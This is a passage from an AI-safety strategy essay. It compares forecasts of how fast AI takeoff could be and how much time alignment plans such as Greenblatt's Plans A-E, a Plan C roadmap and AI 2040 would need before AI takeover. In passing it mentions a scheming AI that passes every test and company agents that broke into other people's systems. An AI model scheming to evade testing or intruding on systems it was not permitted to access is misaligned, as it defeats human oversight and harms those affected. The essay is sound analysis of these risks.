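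That seems right about tools but less convincing about decisions, because the rapid adoption so far has mostly helped companies do what they already wanted to do. Giving alignment a much larger share of a company's chips means taking them from products or from the next model, and slowing down means letting competitors catch up. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly urged the industry to slow its improvement of AI in September, while METR was examining how much the company had sped up. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI published its account of faster research on the same weekend that Pachocki called for a slowdown. Both men may be sincere, but their companies kept accelerating, and each company has a reason to wait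 until the others agree to slow down.

Some incentives favour caution. A company whose agents break into other people's systems faces lawsuits and lost customers, and OpenAI stopped some of its training after its agents did this. But only visible failures create this pressure. If a model behaves well in every test, a weak safety assessment might not hurt the company until it was too late.

A prepared company could probably start large-scale alignment work within weeks of having a capable model, and an unprepared one within a few months. A company whose leaders don't want to give up the compute might never start, however good its tools. Greenblatt likewise expected the risk to depend heavily on how well a company directs the work.

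Outside monitoring might make a promised share of compute harder to abandon. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access similar to that of its internal risk assessment teams, and to have them monitor, among other things, how it allocates compute. Outsiders had no such way to track the 2023 Superalignment pledge, and learned it had failed only when people left or talked to reporters. To check such a promise, evaluators would have to count compute for alignment separately from compute for other safety work. They could report a broken promise but couldn't make the company keep it.

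## How long the period would last without a deliberate slowdown

If no developer slows down, the length of the human-level period depends mostly on how fast AI improves once it does AI research itself. Better AI does more research, which leads to still better AI. But ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and a fixed stock of chips can run only so many experiments. Forecasts range from a few months to many years, largely because people disagree about how much these limits offset the gains from better AI.

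### When progress speeds itself up

*Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill) uses "intelligence explosion" for the rapid rise in capabilities that might follow once AI can design and build more capable AI. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) splits this feedback loop into three links. More capable AI provides more research labour. More labour adds to total research effort, though it adds less if experiments are in short supply. More effort produces more capable AI.

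Whether the loop accelerates depends on how much each round of research yields. Suppose the number of chips is fixed and AI does all the research. Software efficiency is how much AI work those chips can do, so doubling it doubles the number of AI researchers they can run. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Progress accelerates if r is greater than 1, meaning that each doubling of research effort yields more than one doubling of efficiency. More exactly:

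length of the next doubling = length of the last one × 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 2, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.41 times as much research as the one before, but twice as many AI researchers are working on it. So if the last doubling took six months, the next takes 6 × 1.41 ÷ 2, or 4.2 months. If r is 0.8, the next doubling takes 2.4 times as much research, so it takes 7.1 months even with twice as many researchers.

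| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Thousandfold gain (10 doublings) | Millionfold gain (20 doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 months | 1.5 months | 20 months | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 3.8 months | 3.1 years | 4.1 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 7.1 months | 12 months | 12 years | 82 years |

Every row assumes the first doubling takes six months. Small differences in r have very large effects over many doublings, and nobody knows r to within 0.4. The table also leaves out the growing supply of chips, which would shorten the times in every row, and the time needed to train new models, which would lengthen them. Software must reach some limit, so the trends in the top rows can't continue forever.

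Progress could still be very fast with r below 1. Davidson expects automating AI research to make progress two to three times as fast as it is now, even if progress never accelerated after that.

The best recent evidence on the loop comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. The score METR used to track Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). Davidson concludes that the first link is much stronger than he had thought, because a moderate gain in capability brought a large gain in research labour. The second link is also somewhat stronger, because progress roughly doubled in speed without faster growth in the supply of computing power. This rules out the view that more labour achieves almost nothing without more chips, though a shortage of chips could still slow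 progress later. Davidson raised his estimate of the third link's strength only a little, and thinks the evidence still leaves open whether progress would keep accelerating.

### Forecasts of the takeoff

In 2023 Davidson published a model that divided AI software and hardware research into many tasks. It estimated how much more computing power and algorithmic progress would be needed to get from AI that could do 20% of the tasks to AI that could do all of them. With Davidson's settings, the model predicted human-level AI in 2040. Newer data on computing power and algorithms move the date up to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

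In the AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that rate, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July 2026, their preliminary figure for the pace was 75%.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, then built a more careful model. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) runs many simulations with different settings, some based on data and the rest on guesses. Each simulation starts with AI learning to do all of a company's coding. AI then gets better at "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. When its taste matches that of the best human researcher, it counts as a "superhuman AI researcher" and can replace all the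 company's human researchers. Superintelligence comes later, when AI's lead over the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional.

In simulations using forecaster Eli Lifland's settings, AI went from automated coder to superintelligence in under a year 26% of the time and in under three years 43% of the time. Lifland raised these estimates to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model doesn't account for AI speeding up the design and production of chips. That leaves a 40% chance of a takeoff longer than three years, so Lifland's forecast is spread much more widely than the single year in AI 2027 suggests.

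The new model gives a slower takeoff mainly because it uses a lower estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. In the earlier model, each doubling of the speedup that AI gives to research took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the median case of the new model, with taste as the only thing improving, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. Doublings still get shorter in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they shorten at least as fast as in the earlier model. That 17% rises to 35% among simulations in which AI masters coding by 2027, so a fast takeoff is more likely in the model if full coding automation comes early. Kokotajlo has doubts about this link, since a late takeoff could begin with far more computing power.

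The AI Futures Project added training time to its model in August 2026, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, the forecaster who gave some simulations a six-month minimum, also gave each simulation a maximum of two years, five years, ten years or no limit, with equal probability. Halstead added the caps, again, because AI would help to make more chips. A quarter of Halstead's simulated takeoffs therefore reach top-expert-dominating AI within two years of the automated coder, whatever the equations produce. The group's forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without a deliberate slowdown.

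Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start their model later, when AI can do all AI research. The model depends on how much AI speeds up software progress at the start, r, how quickly the benefit of adding parallel researchers declines, and how far software is from its limit. They give about a 60% probability that software improvements alone would fit more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into less than one year, and about a 20% probability that they would fit in more than ten years of progress. More chips would add further progress.

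These results describe how much progress happens in a year, so estimating how long the human-level period would last requires a guess about how much progress separates its beginning from its end. If it takes three years' worth of progress at the recent pace, the period has about a 60% chance of lasting less than a year. If it takes ten years' worth, the chance is about 20%.

Ryan Greenblatt has estimated that a millionfold gain in software efficiency could take a company from 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, thinking at 30 times human speed, to 30 million superintelligent ones thinking at 120 times human speed. Davidson and Houlden quote this estimate but say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers of their own model.

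### How the forecasts changed in 2026

The 1.7-fold speedup implied by METR's assessment of Anthropic surprised the AI Futures Project. In August, Kokotajlo's forecast, the group's most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028.

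They reached this view by several methods. A straight-line extrapolation of research taste gives a superhuman AI researcher by July or September 2027, and extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027. Staff members' estimates of their own productivity give mid-2028. When the group kept only the simulations that matched a 1.7-fold speedup in November, the median date was February 2027. The median moved later when the simulations also had to match a 1.2-fold speedup in May, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 over those months is slower than was typical of the simulations that matched only the November figure.

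If a superhuman AI researcher arrived in July 2027 and top-expert-dominating AI before the end of the year, at most six months would separate them. But the group's forecasts have moved a lot. In December 2025, Lifland's median for the automated coder was mid-2032. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's by a similar amount. By November, Lifland expected a more advanced milestone in 2027. Forecasts of the takeoff's length deserve at least as much doubt, since no takeoff has happened to test them against. Kokotajlo wrote in 2025 that he trusted the model less on takeoff speeds than on dates.

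### What METR's time horizons measure

METR's time horizons involve fewer assumptions than a simulation of the takeoff. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has AI agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the time people needed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts an agent will succeed half the time. A horizon of 27 hours therefore measures how hard the tasks are for people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

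In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour on METR's tasks in March 2025. If the trend continues, the wait for a longer horizon is:

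months needed = 3.6 × log₂(target in hours ÷ 27)

A working month of 167 hours is 2.6 doublings away, or between nine and ten months. A working year of 2,000 hours is 6.2 doublings away, or about 22 months. The two milestones would fall around September 2027 and October 2028, 13 months apart.

The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long people took, including on tasks that nobody finished. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. However, a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At 3.6 months per doubling, an error of that size would move both dates by a little over four months. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people on its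 harder tasks, which might also change the doubling time.

Time horizons of a working month and a working year don't fit the definition of the human-level period's start and end. Most of METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear measures of success. METR bases its human times on skilled people new to a project, who take longer than colleagues who already know it. An AI with a one-month horizon would also fail half its attempts at month-long tasks. Task length can't establish whether people can still correct an AI, because that depends on their safeguards and on what the AI is trying to do.

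METR's harder-to-score tests are more relevant to when the period starts. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is a large part of empirical alignment research, and judging arguments is most of conceptual alignment research, so these results are good evidence that the human-level period had not begun by November 2026, at least with public models. Kinniment and colleagues did find that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so we can't infer from the 27-hour figure how far behind they will be in a year.

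### Why forecasters disagree

The length of the period depends a lot on how well AI learns to judge research that nobody can score quickly. In preliminary results from the AI Futures Project, Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste, but the tasks had checkable answers. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, adapted the group's model to separate two kinds of taste. One is judging whether a gain in a small experiment will carry over to a large one, which researchers can check by running the large one. The other is judging whether a better score means anything outside the test. If both improve at the same rate, the model gives top-expert-dominating AI in June 2027. If the second improves at a sixth of that rate, the date is February 2029, 20 months later.

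The second kind of taste is close to what alignment research needs, so if it improved slowly, the takeoff would take longer, but AI would also become good at alignment research later. The period could even get shorter if AI became dangerous through skills that are easier to test.

Forecasters also disagree about what benchmark results imply for ordinary work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI time horizons are about 20 times longer than on METR's suite for software tasks that are cheap and easy to check, and two or three times shorter for randomly selected tasks inside AI companies. At the current doubling time, AI would be almost 16 months ahead of METR's trend on the easily checked tasks and four to six months behind it on the randomly selected ones.

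Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a much larger gap. Naam took OpenAI's and Google's figures on how their staff use AI and compared them with the time horizons implied by the same models' general benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the implied horizons were 33 times longer than the real ones at OpenAI and 41 times longer at Google. If the gap stayed that size, AI would be about a year and a half behind the trend on everyday research tasks. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly than the trend between June and October. If that continued, the delay would keep getting longer.

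Some of this gap probably comes from how success is measured. As Naam discusses, staff give agents vague tasks and sometimes impossible ones. If more than a fifth of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent could not succeed at 80% of them. Anthropic has published less of this kind of data, so Naam's comparison leaves out the company where METR found the acceleration. Naam's figures are still a good reason not to treat a 27-hour horizon as three days of any researcher's work.

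The remaining disagreement is whether early acceleration will last. Lifland and colleagues project that it will, while Davidson thinks a chip shortage might slow research later and some new algorithms may only appear with larger training runs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, partly because small differences in how fast an exponential accelerates can shift the date a lot.

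### Putting the forecasts on the same scale

Some of the apparent disagreement arises because people measure different intervals. Mowshowitz distinguishes between the arrival of an AI with particular abilities, the point of no return (after which human decisions no longer change the outcome), and a visible takeover. The human-level period ends close to the point of no return, which could come well before or after AI passes a given test of ability.

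| Forecast | Starts with | Ends with | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 scenario, April 2025 | Full automation of coding | Superintelligence | About a year |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | 30% under one year, 60% under three |
| Davidson and Houlden, August 2025 | Full automation of AI research | Three years of progress at the recent pace | About 60% under one year |
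| Davidson and Houlden, August 2025 | Full automation of AI research | Ten years of progress at the recent pace | About 20% under one year |
| Christiano's fast case, September 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Superintelligence | About six months |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% under 14 months |
| Christiano, November 2026, as Mowshowitz reports | November 2026 | Possible takeover by AI | 6–12 months |
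| METR's trend, extended | Horizon of a working month | Horizon of a working year | 13 months |

The two rows that start in November 2026 include time before the human-level period begins, so they don't measure its length. If AI could take over in 12 months but took six months to become good at alignment research, only six months would be left.

Lifland's December forecast is the easiest to convert into an estimate of how long the human-level period would last. It covers the interval between AI being able to do a company's coding and AI meeting the group's demanding definition of superintelligence. AI will probably be able to do the coding before it can do most alignment research, and people will probably lose the ability to correct AI before it meets that definition, so the human-level period would be shorter than the interval. That implies at least a 30% chance that the period lasts less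 than a year and at least a 60% chance that it lasts less than three. Evidence since then points towards a faster takeoff, so both figures are probably too low.

Forecasts that start with full automation of AI research could underestimate or overestimate how long the period would last. AI might do good alignment research while people still lead the work on capabilities, which would add months to the start of the period. Or it might automate capabilities research while its judgement about alignment is still poor. METR's tests of evaluation design make the second case quite plausible.

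About a year seems a reasonable central guess for how long the period would last, though six months or three years are both easily possible. For example, if the takeoff in AI 2027 ran at 65% of the scenario's speed, going from automated coding to superintelligence would take about 18 months. If AI became good at alignment research four months after automating coding, and people lost the ability to correct it four months before superintelligence, the period would last ten months. If AI instead took ten months to become good at alignment research, the period would last four months.

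## How much time published plans ask for

Published plans for aligning AI range in length from a few months to decades, so a period of about a year is near the short end. Much of this range reflects what the planners think companies and governments would agree to. Someone who proposes a six-month plan therefore doesn't necessarily think six months is enough.

### Greenblatt's five plans

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) sorted five plans (one more than the title lists) by political will, meaning how much the people in charge would give up to avoid a takeover by misaligned AI.

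| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, through strong international cooperation | About ten years |
| B | The US government, which secures a lead for its developers | One to three years |
| C | The leaders of the leading AI company | Two to nine months |
| D | A small team inside the company, with little support | Little or none |
| E | Almost nobody | None |

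Under Plan A, countries invest heavily in safety while AI improves slowly. Under Plan C, the company uses its lead to work on safety, then quickly hands over to AI, probably with makeshift methods. The Plan D team has only a little compute, which it uses to have AI do research and to prepare for a handoff that is at least plausibly safe. Under Plan E, building political will is the most useful thing anyone can do.

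Greenblatt put the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These figures are one person's judgement, and the plans differ in more than the time they allow. Governments that could agree on a ten-year slowdown would probably also insist on better security, more compute for safety and a more careful handoff. By Greenblatt's estimates, described earlier, good direction alone can greatly reduce the risk, so the extra ten years probably account for only part of the 68-point difference.

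Greenblatt nevertheless concluded that most effort should go into Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most. Plan A is much safer, but it needs a level of cooperation that may never happen.

### A plan for a company with a short lead

In 2026 Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen expanded Plan C into a more detailed roadmap, which they describe as a very rough draft. It is for a responsible company whose competitors are one to twelve months behind. The company's leaders will make large sacrifices to reduce the risk of takeover, such as slowing down for several months. But they are also inclined to keep going, and will accept a large risk of takeover to improve their odds of winning.

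The roadmap begins with a preparation phase, which lasts until AI more than triples the productivity of labour in AI research or can do almost all of a fairly senior research engineer's job. Judging by the estimates from Kwa and METR, Anthropic may have been close to that point by October 2026.

The company then uses AI to work on safety. By this stage AI is capable enough that scheming is a serious concern, but useful enough to speed up important research. This work includes studying models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned, building tests of alignment, and improving AI's reasoning on questions that are hard to check. Some of it is meant to lengthen the company's lead, for instance by designing technology to verify international agreements or demonstrating dangers that might persuade governments to act.

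The company then pauses capability development once its AI reaches the lowest general capability that would be sufficient for a handoff if the AI were also aligned. An AI at this level could automate both AI research and ongoing safety research, perhaps after some narrow improvements. During the pause, people try to make it trustworthy. They first need good evidence that it isn't scheming, since a scheming AI could behave well in every test without being trustworthy. They can then test how it handles the tasks it will face after the handoff and improve it, holding back some tests to check whether the improvement is real. After the handoff, the AIs also make the strategic decisions.

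The pause comes this late because a more capable AI does more safety research per month, and because researchers get to study something closer to the systems they are worried about. In one estimate, Greenblatt related the two kinds of speedup like this:

speedup of safety research = (speedup of AI research)^0.6

Safety research gains less because it is harder to check. If AI research labour is three times as fast when the company pauses, a six-month pause produces about as much safety research as humans would do in a year. At 15 times, it produces two and a half years' worth, and at 100 times, almost eight. Larsen's 80% range for the speedup at the recommended stopping point is 5 to 100 times, so a six-month pause could produce between 16 months' and almost eight years' worth of human research. The top of that range is probably too high, because Greenblatt expects safety research to fall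 slightly further behind as AI becomes more capable.

Waiting makes sense only if AI below the stopping point is much less dangerous than AI above it. If the company can't safely use AI at the stopping point, it may have to pause earlier. A company with a large lead can stop early and still have time left at the recommended level. Slowing down early may have almost no downside if China, the main foreign rival, progresses mostly by copying leaked American models and algorithms, and American companies have agreed to slow down together. But a company with very strong evidence against scheming might do better to go further before it stops, unless human understanding is what limits the research.

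Greenblatt and Larsen expect the pause to use most of the lead, but some of the lead must remain. After the handoff, the AIs still have to align more capable successors while competitors catch up, and the extra safety work slows development. Suppose a company with a nine-month lead pauses for six months and then advances at 80% of its competitors' speed. The remaining three months of lead would last 15 months. If the company had paused for eight months, the remaining month of lead would last only five months.

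In that time, the AIs might find an alignment method with few enough drawbacks that competitors would adopt it, or get governments to restrict the competitors. Otherwise they have to stay ahead while spending resources on safety. One plan proposed in an online discussion aimed for a gap of more than three years, far longer than Plan C can provide, between having trustworthy AI and having to build much more capable AI to stay competitive.

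Greenblatt and Larsen do not claim that a few months are enough. They write that misaligned AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome of the plan. The company will sometimes have to proceed despite substantial risk, because it expects less careful competitors to be more dangerous. It also won't know very precisely how large the risk is. They expect that in practice companies will act much less reasonably than the plan describes.

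The lead could easily be near the bottom of their range. Cotra told 80,000 Hours she would bet that the top few companies will be within a month of one another when AI starts to automate much of AI research, although the gaps could widen as progress accelerates. A company with a one-month lead that kept one week in reserve could pause for three weeks. By Greenblatt's formula, those three weeks would equal about eight weeks of human safety research at the bottom of Larsen's range and eleven months at the top.

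A company could get more time by letting its competitors overtake it. It would stop improving its AI, put all its resources into safety and give the results to whoever took the lead. The new leader might not use them well, and Greenblatt and Larsen doubt that any chief executive would agree to this plan. They still find it plausible that it will look like the obviously right choice in hindsight.

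Another option is whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a human brain detailed enough to think as the person did, but much faster. People could then do the research at AI speed without having to trust an AI's judgement. The roadmap suggests, with very low confidence, that a huge, well-funded effort could achieve this three to five years after fairly powerful AI arrives. Emulation would therefore be very hard to achieve within Plan B's one to three years and almost hopeless under Plan C.

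### Cotra's and Kokotajlo's estimates

Cotra thinks AI can help with its own alignment only if there is a period when it is very useful for safety research but not yet uncontrollable. She thinks this period has to last at least six months or a year without any drastic slowdown. If AI went from useful to superintelligent in days or weeks, people probably wouldn't notice until it was too late.

That is a minimum for the plan to make sense, and Cotra thinks even 12 months is "just not enough time" to get everything in order. If there were clear warning signs that the world was about to go from automated AI research to vastly superhuman AI in a year, she would want to stretch that transition to ten or twenty years. She would prefer a gradual transition to a ten-year pause, because capability could jump suddenly when work resumed.

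Cotra treats a pause as a matter of degree. At one extreme, all AI labour goes into making better AI, and at the other, none does. If the plan fails, she thinks the most likely reason is that companies won't move enough of that labour to safety. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 excellent researchers might put only 100 on safety. With the same workforce, ten years at that rate would supply a fifth as much safety labour as one year at Greenblatt's 5%.

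Kokotajlo asks for more time than Cotra's minimum. He thinks the work will probably take more than a year, and in the interview Rodriguez and Cox published, he said even a decade probably wouldn't be enough if only humans did the research. But he finds it plausible that a billion human-level AI researchers could solve the problem in a few years if they were aligned, weren't deceptive and thought 100 times as fast as a person.

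In three years, each of those AIs would do 300 years of thinking, and together they would do 300 billion researcher-years of work. Greenblatt's guess, described earlier, was 20 years of work by more than 100,000 AIs, or about two million researcher-years. Kokotajlo's figure amounts to 15 times as much serial thinking and 150,000 times as much labour.

Kokotajlo was describing a workforce he could imagine, not the smallest that would suffice, but the comparison still suggests that a shortage of labour isn't his main worry. At 100 times human speed, Greenblatt's 20 years would take about two and a half months. If Kokotajlo's AIs still need a few years, either the problem takes far more thinking than Greenblatt guessed or most of the time goes to work that faster thinking can't shorten, such as training runs and human review.

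The few years also start only when people have aligned AI researchers, and getting them takes time too. Kokotajlo thinks people would probably succeed if they slowed down and did the work really well, but overall he expects that they won't solve the problem in time.

### Delaying superintelligence to 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) describes year by year how a version of Plan A might go. Greenblatt, Larsen and Kokotajlo are among its six authors, so their estimates are less independent than they look. The scenario is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the plan delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the authors don't think people can prevent superintelligence altogether, but they do think people can slow it down until the world is ready.

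The delay depends on an agreement between the United States and China that both sides can verify. Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing for the scenario, describes the arrangement in his Astral Codex Ten essay *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down the existing ones and move them all into data centres that both sides can inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5% of existing chips. The monitoring technology would take a year or two to develop. According to the summary by Rodriguez and Cox, the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would then add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

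In the early 2030s, both countries let AI improve up to a limit that they raise together. They stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts. Huge numbers of these AIs then work on alignment until around 2040, when people are confident enough to begin handing over. The plan delays superintelligence by ten years, but AIs at this level work on alignment for only about five of them, which is close to Kokotajlo's few years.

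The dates can move, and if alignment is still unsolved in 2040, the pause can go on indefinitely. Even after a handoff, the AIs could take much longer before building superintelligence, and Alexander would let them have until 2100 if they said they needed it. Life would still change quickly during the slowdown. In the scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans still have jobs.

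The plan gives a 5–20% chance of something like this happening, and Kokotajlo thinks the chance of total catastrophe would be roughly 15% even if it did. Greenblatt's 7% for Plan A covered only AI takeover, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with Kokotajlo's figure.

The estimates are hard to compare directly because they cover different intervals.

| Estimate | What the time covers | Length |
|---|---|---|
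| Greenblatt, Plan C | The leading company's lead | Two to nine months |
| Cotra, minimum | AI is useful for safety but not yet uncontrollable, with no drastic slowdown | Six months to a year |
| Greenblatt, Plan B | The lead secured by the US government | One to three years |
| Kokotajlo | Research by aligned, fast, human-level AI | A few years |
| AI 2040 | AI held at the level of top human experts | About five years |
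| AI 2040 | Total delay to superintelligence | Ten years |
| Cotra, preference | From automated AI research to vastly superhuman AI | Ten to twenty years |

Plan C gives researchers somewhat more time than the table suggests, because a pause adds to the time they would have had anyway. If the human-level period would last 10 months without a slowdown and the company pauses for 6, they get 16 months. That is more than Cotra's minimum, but if Kokotajlo's few years means three, it is less than half of what he asks for, and his count starts with AI that people already trust.

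### What extra time would buy

In an online debate about these plans, Larsen said that which plan is worth fighting for depends on how the chance of alignment success changes with the number of years of lead that developers use during the takeoff.

As a made-up example, suppose the chance of success is 30% with no pause, 60% with a six-month pause and 80% with a ten-year pause. A company acting alone could then get most of the benefit, and a treaty would add less. Now suppose the chance is 5% with no pause, 6% with a one-year pause and 60% only after thirty years. A six-month pause would then achieve almost nothing, and a longer one would be worth enormous diplomatic effort.

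The chance of success may also rise in steps as the pause gets longer. If alignment turns out to need two extra training runs of three months each, a company that can pause for five months is hardly better off than one that can pause for three, but one that can pause for six might have a much better chance.

Larsen expects the chance of success to rise substantially as the lead grows from nothing to years or decades. He said his group was trying to survey the people whose judgement on the question it most respects, but he gave no results. If success means avoiding takeover, Greenblatt roughly estimates the chance at 25% under Plan E and 93% under Plan A. These figures don't show how much of the difference comes from time, because the plans differ in many other ways too. For example, a careful company with six months could well do better than a careless one with two years.

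### A slowed takeoff or a halt

Some people think even ten years is too short. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes postponing superintelligence, potentially for decades, until people can develop it safely. AI 2040 includes a long shutdown as an alternative called Plan S, which the AI Futures Project says is a serious proposal and might even be better than Plan A.

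The main objection to waiting so long is that the agreement might collapse. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* gives the example of the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear weapons, which collapsed after thirty years. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, by Alexander's count. Larsen says the agreement often broke down in his group's war games of long halts, and he named this as his main reason for preferring a slowed takeoff.

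If a slowdown collapsed, the world could end up worse off than if nobody had slowed down. Chip factories would have kept running during the slowdown, and Kokotajlo thinks the race could restart with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. If capacity kept growing 3.4-fold a year, Epoch AI's estimate of the current rate, a tenfold increase would take less than two years and a hundredfold increase less than four. The human-level period that followed would probably be shorter than the one people had tried to extend.

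This objection applies to Plan A as well, so Plan A calls for a reversible agreement. If the agreement fails, the two sides would destroy the data centres built since the agreement began, returning the race to roughly where it was. Plan A also calls for AI to improve mainly through more chips rather than better algorithms, because researchers would still know the algorithms after governments had destroyed the chips.

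By 2036 in the scenario, the newer data centres would be doing much of the world's work, so destroying them would wreck the economy. That gives both countries a strong reason to keep the agreement, but also makes the threat to destroy them harder to believe. Algorithms would also keep improving. One critic doubted that governments could more than halve the pace of this progress, because officials would struggle to tell whether a new training method had made AI more capable or just more pleasant to use. If algorithms became ten times as efficient during the agreement, destroying the newer chips would still leave a much faster race.

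The same critic proposed that the two countries destroy the chip factories too, along with the machines needed to build new ones. If the agreement then failed, rebuilding the industry and training advanced AI again would take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to negotiate another. The AI Futures Project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a country would gain more by cheating. A secret project with 100,000 chips might give it a significant advantage if there were no other AI in the world, but not if AI were widespread. The critic thought that spies would probably discover such a project, and that its chips would wear out in about five years.

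Secret projects also limit how long a takeoff can be slowed. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that if each country hid 1.5% of its chips, a hidden project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. This is one reason the plan aims to finish by about 2040. Better verification could extend the limit. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, notes that agreements become more stable once lie detectors work well on people, because a government that refuses the test needs an excuse.

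Supporters of a halt object to the shorter plan for a different reason. They share the doubt, described earlier, that an AI able to do the hardest alignment research would be safe to use. If they are right, the five years at the level of top human experts would be dangerous and produce little that people could rely on. Enhancing human researchers instead would be slow. Kokotajlo thinks greatly raising the whole population's intelligence within 30 years is almost impossible, although other supporters had in mind enhancing smaller groups, which would take less time.

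Larsen replied that people can plausibly get essential work out of AI they don't fully trust, though he wasn't confident. If they can't, he would have Plan A also try to enhance human intelligence. The AI Futures Project said that if safeguards didn't work for AI at the top human level, countries should pause at whatever lower level was safe, and that if alignment took longer than a couple of years, the schedule would get longer. These replies make Plan A more robust, but also more like a halt to AI development. In the bad case, countries would stop at a lower capability and wait for decades, and would have to maintain the agreement throughout.

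One supporter of a halt argued that the two plans hardly differ until they are nearly complete. Both need agreement between the United States and China, and verified control of chips. The body that enforced a halt could also let development resume once there was a convincing case that it was safe. Larsen answered that a halt would hold back alignment research on the kinds of AI that companies actually build, so such a case might take much longer to make. The AI Futures Project also pointed out that a halt is worth less if AI stays too weak to do useful research during it.

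Larsen thinks that only someone nearly certain that current alignment methods will fail should give up Plan A for a halt. That seems too strong, because someone less pessimistic about the methods could still doubt that people would notice in time if AI was producing unreliable research. Evidence from the next few years could narrow the disagreement. The case for a slowed takeoff gets much stronger if AI becomes good at conceptual alignment research while people can still check its work, but the case for stopping sooner gets much stronger if AI automates the rest of AI research first.

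## Whether a short or uneven period is worth planning for

If the human-level period will probably be too short for the research, people might do better to put their effort into something else, such as persuading governments to slow AI down. The choice depends on how likely the period is to be long enough, how much preparation would lower the risk in each case, and what else the same effort could achieve. A simple sum gives the value of preparing:

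value of preparing = p × L + (1 − p) × S

Here p is the chance that the period is long enough. L is the number of percentage points by which preparation lowers the risk of catastrophe if the period is long enough, and S is the reduction if it is too short.

Preparation can be worthwhile even if the period will probably be too short. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance the period is long enough. Preparation lowers the risk by 10 percentage points if it is, and by one point if it isn't, because partly finished research still helps a little. The expected reduction is 3.7 points. If campaigning for a slowdown would lower the risk by 2 points, preparation is the better use of the effort, as it would be whenever the chance of a long enough period is above about 11%.

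If the chance is still 30%, but preparation lowers the risk by only 5 points when the period is long enough and raises it by one point when it isn't, the expected reduction falls to 0.8 points and the campaign is better. Preparation could do harm in several of the ways Carlsmith lists. The hope that AI will solve alignment might give companies an excuse to push ahead, make people complacent, or distract them from slowing down. Tools built for alignment research might also speed up capabilities research.

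Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends the same kind of weighing for the question of how soon advanced AI will arrive, multiplying each scenario's probability by how much good people could do in it. Some people think they can do the most good if it arrives soon. A commenter on *Broad timelines* argued that fewer people are working on that scenario, that it is riskier, and that it is easier to plan for because less will have changed by then.

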